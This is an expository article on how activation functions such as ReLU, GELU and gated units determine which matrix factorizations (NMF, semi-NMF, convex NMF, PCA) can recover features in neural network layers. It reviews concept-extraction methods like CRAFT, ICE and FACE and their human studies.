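# How a network's activation function affects which decompositions recover its features

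## What is being decomposed, and what an activation function rules out

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through many layers to produce an output, and each layer represents the input as a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers mean. One of their main methods is to split each list into simpler parts called features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a dog" or "is written in French". The usual mathematical tool is matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers as the product of two simpler tables.

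Factorizations differ mainly in which of their numbers may be negative. Each layer of neurons in a network passes its numbers through a nonlinear function, called the activation function, and only some activation functions can output negative numbers. If a factorization doesn't allow negative numbers where the network's features require them, it cannot express those features, however well it fits the data.

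### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, usually with a constant added, to get its pre-activation. It then applies the activation function to get its activation. For example, a neuron with weights 1 and −3, no added constant, and inputs 2 and 1 has a pre-activation of −1. Under ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, its activation is 0. Under tanh, an S-shaped function, it is about −0.76.

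In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the neurons sit in the MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron). These alternate with attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, write the MLP layer, leaving out constants, as

MLP(h) = W_V σ(W_K h) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_m v_m

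Here h is the vector that enters the layer, W_K holds the input weights of the m neurons, σ is the activation function, and a₁ to a_m are the activations. Each neuron's output vector v is one column of W_V. The layer's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

The layer adds that output to a running vector called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the transformer in which the stream at any depth equals the input token's vector plus everything the attention and MLP layers have added up to that point. The stream usually has far fewer dimensions than the MLP layer has neurons. A researcher can therefore decompose a transformer's state either at the neurons or in the stream, and the activation function acts directly only on the neurons.

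### Directions times strengths

Suppose a researcher runs n inputs through the network and records the m activations for each. Stacked side by side, the records form a matrix A with m rows and n columns. A decomposition, or factorization, is an approximation

A ≈ ZY

in which Z has k columns, the feature directions, and Y has k rows of coefficients, one for each feature. A coefficient gives the strength of one feature on one input. For a single input the formula reads a ≈ y₁z₁ + … + y_k z_k. Behind it stands an assumption, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, spell out: the network represents each feature by a fixed direction, and features that are present together simply add. Shafran and colleagues use the same notation for neuron activations. Multiplying one of their directions z by W_V gives the vector that the feature contributes to the residual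 stream.

Without further conditions, the problem has no single answer. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) explains that for any invertible matrix Q, the product of ZQ and Q⁻¹Y is again ZY. Each choice of Q mixes the directions differently and fits the data equally well. Every usable method therefore adds constraints, and these determine which answer it returns.

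| Method | Data A | Directions Z | Coefficients Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA (principal component analysis) | any sign, with the average subtracted | any sign, at right angles to one another | any sign |
| NMF (non-negative matrix factorization) | zero or above | zero or above | zero or above |
| Semi-NMF | any sign | any sign | zero or above |
| Convex NMF | any sign | weighted averages of columns of A | zero or above |
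| Sparse dictionary, one-sided | any sign | any sign, often more directions than neurons | zero or above, few of them non-zero |
| Sparse dictionary, two-sided | any sign | any sign, often more directions than neurons | any sign, few of them non-zero |

Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, introduced the two middle variants, semi-NMF and convex NMF. They arrived at semi-NMF through clustering. K-means clustering is already a factorization, in which the columns of Z are cluster averages and each input has a coefficient of 1 for its own cluster and 0 for the rest. Semi-NMF lets the coefficients take any non-negative value. Convex NMF keeps the directions close to the data by making each one a weighted average of data columns. ReLU activations are non-negative, so their averages are too, and convex NMF on ReLU activations is therefore a special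 case of NMF.

Researchers usually fit a one-sided sparse dictionary with a sparse autoencoder, a small, separately trained network that computes the coefficients from an activation vector and then rebuilds the vector from them. A penalty keeps most of the coefficients at zero. The autoencoder typically has its own ReLU, which makes the coefficients non-negative whatever activation function the network under study uses.

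Requiring the coefficients to be non-negative hardly worsens the fit. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, prove that any signed factorization with k directions can be turned into a semi-NMF by adding one direction. For example, we can rewrite the point 3z₁ − 2z₂ by adding the direction −(z₁ + z₂) and raising all three coefficients by 2. They become 5, 0 and 2, and the sum is still 3z₁ − 2z₂. The extra direction is unnecessary when all the non-zero data vectors lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin. Non-negative data always meet this condition, because the entries of a non-zero column add up to more than zero. For a five-by-seven matrix with mixed signs from Ding and colleagues, the best signed factorization with two directions had an error of 0.27940, and semi-NMF had an error of 0.27944.

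The constraint that limits the fit is therefore NMF's requirement that the directions have no negative entries. Whether that requirement is reasonable depends on the activation function.

### What each activation function can output

| Activation function | Formula | Possible activations |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | zero and above |
| GELU | x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x | above about −0.17 |
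| SiLU | x / (1 + e⁻ˣ) | above about −0.28 |
| tanh | (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ) | between −1 and 1 |
| Gated unit, SwiGLU | SiLU(u) · v | any real number |
| Gated unit, GEGLU | GELU(u) · v | any real number |

GELU and SiLU reach their lower limits where their derivatives are zero, at pre-activations of about −0.75 and −1.28 respectively. Below those points, both curves rise back towards zero, so a strongly negative pre-activation gives an activation close to zero. GELU, for example, outputs about −0.05 at −2 and −0.004 at −3. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, note that x · sigmoid(1.7x) closely approximates GELU. That expression is SiLU shrunk by a factor of 1.7 in both directions.

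A gated unit computes two weighted sums of the same input, u and v. It applies the activation function only to u, then multiplies the result by v. Because v can be any number, the product can be too. The field has moved toward gated units. Barez and colleagues note that the original transformer used ReLU, while Llama 3 uses SwiGLU, which is gated.

### From non-negative activations to non-negative directions

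Suppose a layer uses ReLU, so its activations are never negative, and suppose that on at least one input only one feature has a nonzero coefficient. On that input the activation vector is a = yz, where y is that coefficient and z is the feature's direction. If y is positive, z cannot have a negative entry, because a has none.

The argument requires only one such input for each feature, with no theory of training and no statistics. It also shows that a feature cannot occur alone with a positive coefficient on one input and a negative coefficient on another, because its direction would have to be both non-negative and non-positive, and only the zero vector is both. So if each pole of a feature like "warm versus cold" sometimes occurs alone, a ReLU layer cannot represent the feature along one direction with zero activation in the middle, and needs a separate direction for each pole.

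This is a reason to use NMF on ReLU neurons that doesn't apply elsewhere, and it counts against PCA. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, point out that PCA's reconstruction of a ReLU layer's activations can contain negative values, which the layer can never produce. How well NMF works on trained image networks has to be tested experimentally.

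However, this argument applies only when a feature is literally alone in the activation vector. PCA usually begins by subtracting the average activation vector, so the centred data have both positive and negative entries even under ReLU. The argument also doesn't apply if every activation vector contains a constant background, because then no feature ever occurs alone.

An example with two neurons shows how NMF can fail to recover the true directions. Let "dog" have the direction (1, 1) and "puppy" the direction (1, −1), and let "puppy" never appear without "dog" at equal or greater strength. An adult dog gives the activations (1, 1), and a puppy gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0). The activations are never negative, but NMF cannot return the "puppy" direction because it has a negative entry. NMF can instead fit the data perfectly with (1, 1) and (1, 0), which amount to "adult dog" and "puppy",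 or with the two neuron axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Semi-NMF can express the true pair, but its objective does not favor that pair over the others.

Suppose a layer with three neurons has three features with directions (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), which occur only in pairs of equal strength. The three possible pairs produce the activations (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), so each neuron appears to represent a separate feature. The activations contain no evidence of the signed features, and only outside knowledge of the inputs could reveal them.

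A weaker version of the argument applies between these extremes. Suppose a feature occurs with strength y alongside other features whose strengths sum to s, and none of their directions has an entry larger than M at a given neuron. The feature's own entry at that neuron must then be at least −Ms/y, or the activation would fall below zero. If the other features are together a tenth as strong as the feature, its entry can be no lower than −M/10. The constraint is therefore nearly as tight when a feature occurs almost alone as when it occurs alone, and small errors in the approximation A ≈ ZY likewise loosen it only a little.

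NMF researchers call this condition separability. In *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) explain geometrically that, once the data are suitably scaled, the feature directions are themselves columns of the data. Analysts of satellite images speak of pure pixels, each showing one material, and topic modelers speak of anchor words. A method that picks the set of directions enclosing the smallest volume can also identify the features' directions under a weaker condition, which requires the coefficients to be well spread out. This implies, among other things, that each of r features is exactly absent from at least r − 1 inputs.

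Two details of that theory limit what it can guarantee for neural networks. Most of the proofs don't use the sign of the directions, so the answer's uniqueness depends on which coefficients are zero. Non-negative activations justify NMF's constraint but don't make its answer unique. The theorems of Barbarino and colleagues also assume linearly independent directions, which means there can be no more features than neurons. Many interpretability researchers believe that trained networks violate this assumption.

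### How the argument weakens for GELU

A GELU activation can't fall below about −0.17, but it can rise without limit. A feature that occurs alone with strength y therefore satisfies yz ≥ −0.17 at every neuron, where z is that neuron's entry in the feature's direction. Each entry is then at least −0.17/y, and the bound is tightest when the feature occurs alone at its strongest. If the feature alone drives its main neuron to an activation of 10, no negative entry can be larger in magnitude than 1.7 per cent of the main entry. If the main neuron only ever reaches 0.5, the limit is 34 per cent, so the direction can have substantial negative entries.

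The bound also applies to each neuron separately, and a layer has thousands of neurons, so small negative values can add up. Nine hundred neurons at −0.1 form a vector of length 3, the same length as the contribution of a single neuron at +3. A direction can therefore have half of its squared length in negative entries even though each entry is small. The same reasoning holds for SiLU, with 0.28 in place of 0.17. It doesn't constrain signs for tanh, whose range is symmetric, and it provides no constraint at all for gated units.

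Adding 0.17 to every entry makes NMF applicable to GELU activations. Similarly, *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes NMF on numerical summaries of map pixels after subtracting each dimension's minimum. But after the GELU shift, a silent neuron has the value 0.17, every input has the same constant background, and no feature occurs alone. The non-negative directions that NMF then finds describe the shifted data, and the argument from solitary features gives no reason to expect them to match the network's own.

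### Why the argument stops at the residual stream

None of this applies to the residual stream, even in a network whose neurons all use ReLU. The stream receives sums of the neurons' output vectors, whose entries can be positive or negative. Suppose two ReLU neurons have the output vectors (−2, 1) and (1, −3). When only the first is active, with activation 1, the layer adds (−2, 1) to the stream. A feature with the non-negative direction (1, 1) in neuron space becomes (−1, −2) in the stream.

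A ReLU layer can only add positive multiples of its output vectors, but this restricts the output only if all those vectors lie on one side of a plane through the origin. Otherwise, their positive combinations reach every point of the space, just as three vectors at 120 degrees to one another cover a whole plane. A layer with several times more neurons than the stream has dimensions will hardly ever have all its output vectors on one side.

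Classical NMF requires nonnegative data, so it does not suit the residual stream or GELU neurons, which can take negative values, but this objection does not apply to neurons after a ReLU. Barez and colleagues write that classical NMF does not suit neural network activations because these can be negative, which is too broad. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) gives the same reason for preferring semi-NMF, but applies it only to the representations it studies, which do contain negative values. Choosing a factorization based on sign therefore requires knowing where in the network the data came from.

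### Special axes and shared neurons

Whether a vector is non-negative depends on the axes. For example, rotating (1, 0) clockwise by 45 degrees gives it a negative entry. In neuron space the axes are fixed, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. ReLU turns the pre-activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate them counterclockwise by 45 degrees, to (1.41, 0), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the result depends on which axes ReLU acts along, researchers say that the neurons form a privileged basis.

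The residual stream has no such axes. Elhage and colleagues explain this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words. If you apply any invertible matrix to the embedding and its inverse to the weights that read it, the model computes exactly what it did before. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with single neurons but does not guarantee it.

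Features often don't line up with individual neurons. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage et al.) mentions a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. Such a neuron is polysemantic, whereas one that responds to a single feature is monosemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension. One feature pushes the value up and the other pushes it down, so 1 signals the first and −1 the second. The scheme fails only when both features are present, which is rare if each is rare, although how well the features' strengths can be recovered depends on the readout.

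A single ReLU neuron cannot store that pair, and the sign argument also limits superposition across several neurons. Two non-negative vectors are never more than 90 degrees apart. Three features can spread out at 120 degrees in a plane without sign limits, but in the space of two ReLU neurons, three features that each occur alone must fit within a quarter of the plane. Their overlaps are zero or positive, so the presence of one can look like a weak presence of another but never like its opposite.

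If two features sometimes occur alone in a ReLU layer, a polysemantic neuron that responds to both also proves that their directions overlap, meaning that they are not perpendicular. Such directions have no negative entries, so their dot product is a sum of non-negative products, which is zero only if the features have no neuron in common. Shi and colleagues stress that polysemantic neurons need not indicate overlap when negative entries are allowed. For example, if two perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron, are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both while the directions stay perpendicular, but one direction now has a negative entry. Even in a ReLU layer, overlap alone does not prove that there are more features than neurons.

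The geometry suggests asking which values a layer can output, including which signs, and which directions the layer's own operations single out. The activation function's range gives only an outer limit on the values, since the weights may confine the activations much further. A tanh layer, for example, could in principle output only positive values. For most activation functions, the directions singled out are those of the individual neurons, but if a function is symmetric under all rotations, it gives the neurons no special status.

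Activation functions also differ in whether one neuron's value affects another neuron's activation. ReLU, GELU, SiLU and tanh compute each activation from a single pre-activation. In some other functions, a large value at one neuron reduces the values at its neighbours, which is called lateral inhibition. These functions limit which combinations of activations can occur, so a table of ranges for single neurons omits the property that might separate the features.

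## ReLU image classifiers and non-negative matrix factorization

Researchers first linked NMF to the activation function in image classifiers. Most of these classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which apply the same neurons at every position of a grid over the image. In *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) pointed out that many such networks use ReLU, so their activations are non-negative and NMF is "naturally applicable". As far as they knew, nobody had used NMF on a trained network's activations before.

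That only establishes that the method can run. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) found that people understood NMF's features better than PCA's. They proposed that this was because only positive values are meaningful in a ReLU network. This second claim is empirical and much harder to establish.

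### From patches to concept scores

A deep layer with a 7-by-7 grid and 512 neurons turns one photograph into 49 lists of 512 activations, one for each patch. Collins and colleagues stack the lists from all their photographs into a single matrix, ignoring where each patch came from. NMF then approximates each list as a sum of k feature directions with non-negative coefficients. These papers call the directions concepts. Each coefficient belongs to a known patch, so putting one concept's coefficients back on the grid gives a heat map of where the concept occurs. In photographs of a gymnast, the single concept found with k = 1 covered most of her body. Increasing k to 2 separated her midsection from her limbs, increasing it to 3 separated her arms from her legs, and increasing it to 4 added a concept for the beam.

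Collins and colleagues scored the method by drawing boxes around the heat maps and comparing them with boxes drawn by people. On a standard collection of photographs, 42.9 per cent of the boxes matched on average. The best earlier method, which clustered activations with k-means, reached 42.0 per cent. They did not run PCA, and argued that its positive and negative entries cancel, which makes single directions hard to interpret.

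Zhang and colleagues' method, ICE, factorizes the same kind of matrix for one image class at a time and also measures each concept's importance. In many convolutional networks, the last layer averages each neuron over the grid and computes the class score as a weighted sum of those averages. In these networks, a concept's importance is the sum of the entries of its direction, each multiplied by the class weight for that neuron.

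In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) use random crops instead of grid positions. They collect the images the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, and cut crops from them. They enlarge each crop to full size, run it through the network and average each neuron's activation over the grid, which gives one list of activations per crop. NMF splits these lists into 25 concepts. For a new image, they keep the concept directions fixed and find the best-fitting non-negative coefficients.

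CRAFT measures a concept's importance by multiplying the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilding the activations and passing them through the rest of the network. The importance, called the total Sobol index, is the average share of the output's variance that would remain if all the other concepts stayed fixed. If a concept is hard to understand, the researchers split it into sub-concepts by factorizing an earlier layer's activations on the 10 per cent of crops where the concept is strongest.

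*Explaining Digital Pathology Models via Clustering Activations* (2025) applies NMF to networks that examine tissue slides. It uses a layer's outputs after ReLU because NMF requires non-negative data.

### A small example

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and three patches give the activations (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). NMF with two concepts returns (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The third patch is their sum, so it has a coefficient of 1 for each. If the class score is twice the first neuron plus the second minus the third, the first concept has an importance of 2 + 1 = 3 and the second has 1 − 1 = 0. The third patch scores 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, all of it from the first concept.

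Singular value decomposition (SVD), which is PCA without subtracting the average, returns (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1), apart from scaling. These directions also fit the patches perfectly. The first patch is half the first direction plus half the second, the second patch is half the first direction minus half the second, and the third patch is the first direction alone. But (1, 0, −1) describes a contrast between the two parts, and no ReLU layer can produce it as an activation vector.

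Ordinary PCA also has no unique solution for these data. Once we subtract the average, the three patches vary equally in every direction of their plane, so any two perpendicular directions in that plane do equally well. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) proves that PCA recovers the true concepts if their directions are perpendicular and their strengths are uncorrelated and have unequal variances, but the example violates all three conditions.

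K-means doesn't find the two parts reliably either. The three patches are equally far from one another, so with two clusters it has to merge an arbitrary pair. With three clusters it returns the patches themselves, and (1, 2, 1) becomes a third concept instead of a combination of the two parts.

### When NMF has only one answer

Non-negativity alone does not always determine which features NMF returns. Suppose a layer has two neurons and we observe only (2, 1) and (1, 2). NMF can return these two vectors as its concepts, or it can return the axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with coefficients 2 and 1 for the first observation and 1 and 2 for the second. Both pairs fit exactly, as do (3, 1) and (1, 3) and any other pair of non-negative directions with both observations between them. With the axes, each neuron has its own feature, while in every other pair the features share at least one neuron.

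With two concepts, an exact NMF is unique, apart from order and scale, when each concept occurs alone on some patch and each has a neuron that responds only to it. The three-neuron example meets both conditions, because the first two patches each contain one concept, the first neuron responds only to the first concept, and the third neuron responds only to the second. The two-neuron example does not meet both, because neither concept has its own neuron if the true concepts are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and neither occurs alone if they are the axes.

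With more concepts, a looser condition is enough. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) shows that NMF's answer is unique if both the coefficients and the directions are "sufficiently scattered". This means that every concept must be completely absent from a varied enough set of patches, and a varied enough set of neurons must not respond to it at all. Minimum-volume methods don't need the condition on neurons, and in the two-neuron example they would pick (2, 1) and (1, 2).

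Trained networks probably don't meet these conditions. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) calls the strict version, in which every concept has a patch that contains only that concept and a neuron that responds only to it, rather strong and says that most data sets do not satisfy it. The looser version still requires neurons that don't respond to a given concept at all, and these are scarcer when neurons are polysemantic. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) also states the theorem only for exact factorizations in which the number of concepts equals the rank of the data, and a factorization with twenty-five concepts is far from exact on a real layer.

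ReLU may help NMF recover concepts, more because it outputs exact zeros than because its outputs are non-negative. In an exact NMF, concepts' contributions to a neuron's output cannot cancel, so if the neuron outputs zero on a patch, every concept present on that patch must have a zero entry at that neuron. Softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, is always positive, so its outputs never provide this information, although NMF can run on them just as well. CRAFT also loses some of this information by averaging over the grid, because a neuron's average is zero only if the neuron outputs zero across the whole crop. However, a small crop is more likely than a whole image to contain a single concept.

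Fel, Picard and colleagues acknowledge that CRAFT does not guarantee a unique solution, and report that results varied little between runs. This is somewhat reassuring about the algorithm, but runs that start from similar points can agree on one solution even when many others are equally good.

### Reconstruction and stability

Fel, Boutin and colleagues made the broadest computational comparison. They applied PCA, k-means and NMF to the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers, using ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 16,000 images per class. Each cell of the table gives results for EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, in that order.

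| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
| Share of coefficients that are zero | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Change in concepts between subsets of the data (lower is better) | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
| Distance between the real and rebuilt distributions (lower is better) | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
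| Distance from a rebuilt activation to the nearest real one (lower is better) | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

PCA has the lowest reconstruction error because no other factorization with the same number of directions can do better on average. NMF's error is only 0.02 to 0.03 higher. K-means has a much higher error because it describes each image with a single concept.

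The clearest difference between NMF and PCA is stability. PCA's concepts changed more than twice as much as NMF's when the researchers extracted them from different subsets of the images. Some of this extra change may have little to do with what the concepts mean. The sign of a PCA direction is arbitrary, so a flipped sign counts as a change unless the matching procedure ignores sign. Directions with nearly equal variance can also rotate freely, as in the three-neuron example.

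The last row comes closest to testing the sign argument, because negative values in PCA's reconstructions should increase PCA's distance. PCA does worst on all three networks, though by only 0.01 on MobileNetV2. The distance also reflects any other way a reconstruction can be unrealistic, so it doesn't isolate the effect of negative values.

To compare how the methods affect the network's output, Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations of two ResNet50 classifiers with reconstructions from 5 to 50 concepts. They measured how often the predicted class stayed the same and how much the class score changed. PCA was again best, NMF was close behind but fell further back as the number of concepts grew, and clustering was worst. NMF therefore has no advantage over PCA in reconstruction or fidelity, so its advantage must lie in how well people understand the concepts.

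### What people could recognize

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 157 participants recruited online. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, one for each combination of three methods and three classifiers. Two classifiers were trained on ImageNet and the third on photographs of birds. In each trial, participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and five rows of example images, each row illustrating a concept from the same class. They chose the row that matched the highlighted concept. Each participant had 5 practice images and 15 test images, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 20 per cent, the score expected from guessing.

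| Classifier | NMF | K-means | PCA | p-value, NMF against k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | 0.159 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% | 0.019 |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% | 1.00 |

NMF beat PCA on every classifier (p < 0.001 each time) but clearly beat k-means on only one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF is at least as interpretable as clustering. Participants also described each concept in one or two words, and the bird photographs were the only images for which these descriptions agreed significantly more for NMF than for PCA. Confidence did not track accuracy on the two ImageNet classifiers, where the PCA groups were far less accurate than the NMF groups but slightly, though not significantly, more confident.

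Zhang and colleagues illustrated each concept with the images that scored highest on it, which may have put PCA at a disadvantage. A PCA direction has two ends, and this procedure shows only one of them. If a direction contrasts eyes with mouths, participants would see only one of the two.

Fel, Picard and colleagues instead measured how useful the explanations were to people. Participants studied a classifier's decisions together with explanations, then predicted its decisions on new images without explanations. The score is their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations, so 1 means the explanations made no difference. The comparison method, ACE, cuts images into segments and clusters the segments' activations with k-means.

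| Task | Participants | CRAFT | CRAFT, concepts only | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, with a biased classifier | 84 | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.15 |
| Leaves, which untrained people find hard to classify | 87 | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| Two species of fox | 79 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

CRAFT helped people a lot on the first task and somewhat on the second. On the third, people did worse with any of these explanations than with none. The scores can't be credited to NMF alone, because CRAFT and ACE also differ in how they divide the images and rank the concepts, and the study had no PCA group.

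In a separate test, 73 volunteers tried to find the odd one out among five image crops, four of which shared a concept. Machine learning experts succeeded 70 per cent of the time and other people 61 per cent, against 20 per cent for guessing. With sub-concepts from an earlier layer, the figures rose to 75 and 67 per cent, but only the non-experts' improvement was significant. People therefore find NMF's concepts coherent, but the test did not compare them with concepts from another method.

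*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used an automated index of interpretability to score directions in a ResNet50, with PCA and NMF among the baselines. The directions it singles out as more interpretable than individual neurons came from k-means.

### Whether the network uses the concepts

A concept that people can understand may play little part in the network's decision. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) show that this can happen even when reconstruction error is low. They took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced the activations with NMF reconstructions. For one class, trains, only 40 per cent of the images kept the right label when the reconstructions came from CRAFT. A small error in the activations can greatly change the classifier's output if it lies in a direction to which the classifier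 is sensitive.

FACE adds a second term to NMF's objective. In the notation A ≈ ZY, it minimizes

½‖A − ZY‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(ZY))

Here h turns activations into class probabilities, KL measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first, and λ sets the weight of the KL term. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, ICE had the lowest reconstruction error of the three methods (0.296) but the largest change in predictions (0.359). On the same two measures, CRAFT had 0.451 and 0.240, and FACE had 0.497 and 0.220.

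FACE minimizes the change in predictions, so its lead on that measure is unsurprising. A more independent test measures how far accuracy falls as the most important concepts are removed one at a time. FACE scored 0.891, CRAFT 0.752 and ICE 0.484, where higher is better. Bhusal and colleagues did no human study, so it is unknown whether the extra term makes concepts easier or harder to understand.

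FACE's extra term doesn't make the factorization unique, because both parts of the objective depend only on the product ZY, so two factorizations with the same product get the same score. In the two-neuron example, (2, 1) and (1, 2) score the same as the plain axes under FACE, as they do under ordinary NMF. CRAFT, ICE and FACE all use non-negative directions and coefficients, but they disagree in practice. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept was the hair, ICE's was the forehead, and FACE's was the facial features.

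### Whether ReLU explains NMF's advantage

The human studies support only the claim that people recognize NMF's concepts better than PCA's on ReLU classifiers. Zhang and colleagues offer ReLU as an explanation after the fact, and write that they "assumed" only positive values make sense in these networks. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Unlike NMF, PCA subtracts the average, keeps its directions at right angles, and allows both negative coefficients and negative directions, and any of these differences could explain the result.

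Fel, Boutin and colleagues describe a weakness of PCA that would arise with any activation function. If every image of a dog contains a dog's head, the head contributes nothing to the variation between images, so PCA can miss it. Barez and colleagues give another general reason to prefer NMF. Its features only add to the representation, which makes each one's contribution easier to interpret.

The k-means results have several possible explanations. Its cluster averages are non-negative on ReLU data, and it did much better than PCA on two of the three classifiers, as the sign argument would predict. But k-means also has non-negative coefficients and doesn't require its directions to be orthogonal. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) proves that non-negative coefficients alone confine every reconstruction to a cone spanned by the concept directions, and that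 this holds for NMF, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders with a ReLU. If this constraint is what makes concepts understandable, the network's activation function may matter little.

NMF's stability advantage over PCA was about as large on EfficientNetV2 as on ResNet50, even though EfficientNetV2 in its standard form uses SiLU, which can output small negative values. This is weak evidence against a special role for ReLU, because the networks differ in many other ways and SiLU's outputs are still mostly positive. Fel, Picard and colleagues also ran CRAFT on a ResNet50 with random weights. The activations were still non-negative, but the concepts mainly reflected the colors in the image, so non-negative activations are not enough to give meaningful concepts without training.

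A direct test of the ReLU explanation would change one thing at a time. One test would compare NMF with semi-NMF on the same ReLU layer, so that only the signs allowed in the directions differ. Another would train the same classifier with ReLU and with an activation function that has substantial negative outputs, then repeat the human study on both. None of these studies ran either test, so the explanation remains plausible but untested.

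## Transformer layers and factorizations with signed features

Most transformers don't use ReLU, so researchers factorizing their activations had to decide how to handle negative values. In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) write that NMF "cannot be applied to transformers" because GELU produces negative activations. They instead use convex NMF, which accepts data of either sign. NMF is unsuitable for their data, but not because of GELU.

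### Where the negative values come from

Kowal and colleagues factorize the keys of attention heads in four video transformers. An attention head computes a key for each position in the input and compares it with another vector, the query, to determine how much information to take from that position. Each entry of a key is a weighted sum of values from the residual stream, with no activation function afterwards. Both the weights and the keys include positive and negative values. If someone retrained these models with ReLU in every MLP layer, the keys would still contain negative values.

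GELU produces some negative activations, so plain NMF cannot be applied directly to the neurons, but setting those activations to zero often loses little. This gives the closest non-negative data. If a neuron's pre-activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it removes about 2 per cent of the total squared activation. If the mean is −1, so that the neuron is usually off, it removes about 17 per cent. For data spread symmetrically around zero, which is a more natural model for keys or the residual stream, it would remove half.

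These percentages measure only how much of the data NMF would have to discard. Small negative values might still matter to later layers, and trained neurons don't have exactly normal pre-activations. But factorizing keys or the residual stream requires signed directions whatever the activation function is, while a researcher can factorize GELU neurons with or without them.

### Convex NMF

Convex NMF makes each feature direction a weighted average of activation vectors. In the notation A ≈ ZY, it sets Z = AG, where each column of G holds non-negative weights that add up to one, and it minimizes

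‖A − AGY‖², with G ≥ 0 and Y ≥ 0

A direction can therefore have a negative entry only where some activation vector in the data does. On GELU neurons, for example, no direction can have an entry below −0.17. The drawback is that convex NMF cannot find a direction outside the range of the data. In the earlier example, where adult dogs give the activations (1, 1) and puppies give (2, 0), it cannot return the true "puppy" direction, (1, −1), because no average of the two vectors points that way.

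Kowal and colleagues apply this to regions of video. They group neighbouring positions with similar keys into connected space-time regions, average the keys in each region, and factorize the averages from 30 videos. Their printed formula puts one region in each row of the data matrix. Read literally, the formula averages the entries of the keys instead of the regions, and makes the concept directions non-negative and the coefficients signed. This is probably a notation error, since they cite Ding and colleagues for the method, but anyone who reimplements it should check the matrix's orientation.

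One of the models tracks objects that go out of sight. Its best concept for the containers that hide them overlapped the containers' true outlines by 73.8 per cent, compared with 78.2 per cent for the trained model's own output and 43.3 per cent for concepts from random crops of the video. But none of the comparisons replaces convex NMF with another factorization, so they give no evidence about which factorization suits a transformer.

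### Comparing ResNets with vision transformers

Choosing the factorization by architecture can distort comparisons between architectures. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compares pairs of image classifiers by their concepts. It uses NMF for ResNets, because they have ReLU layers, and semi-NMF for vision transformers.

For each class of image, they cut 100 images into 16 patches each and factorize one network's activations on those patches into 10 concepts. They then fit a sparse linear regression that predicts each concept's coefficients from the other network's activations. If the predictions correlate well with the real coefficients on new images, the other network also contains that concept.

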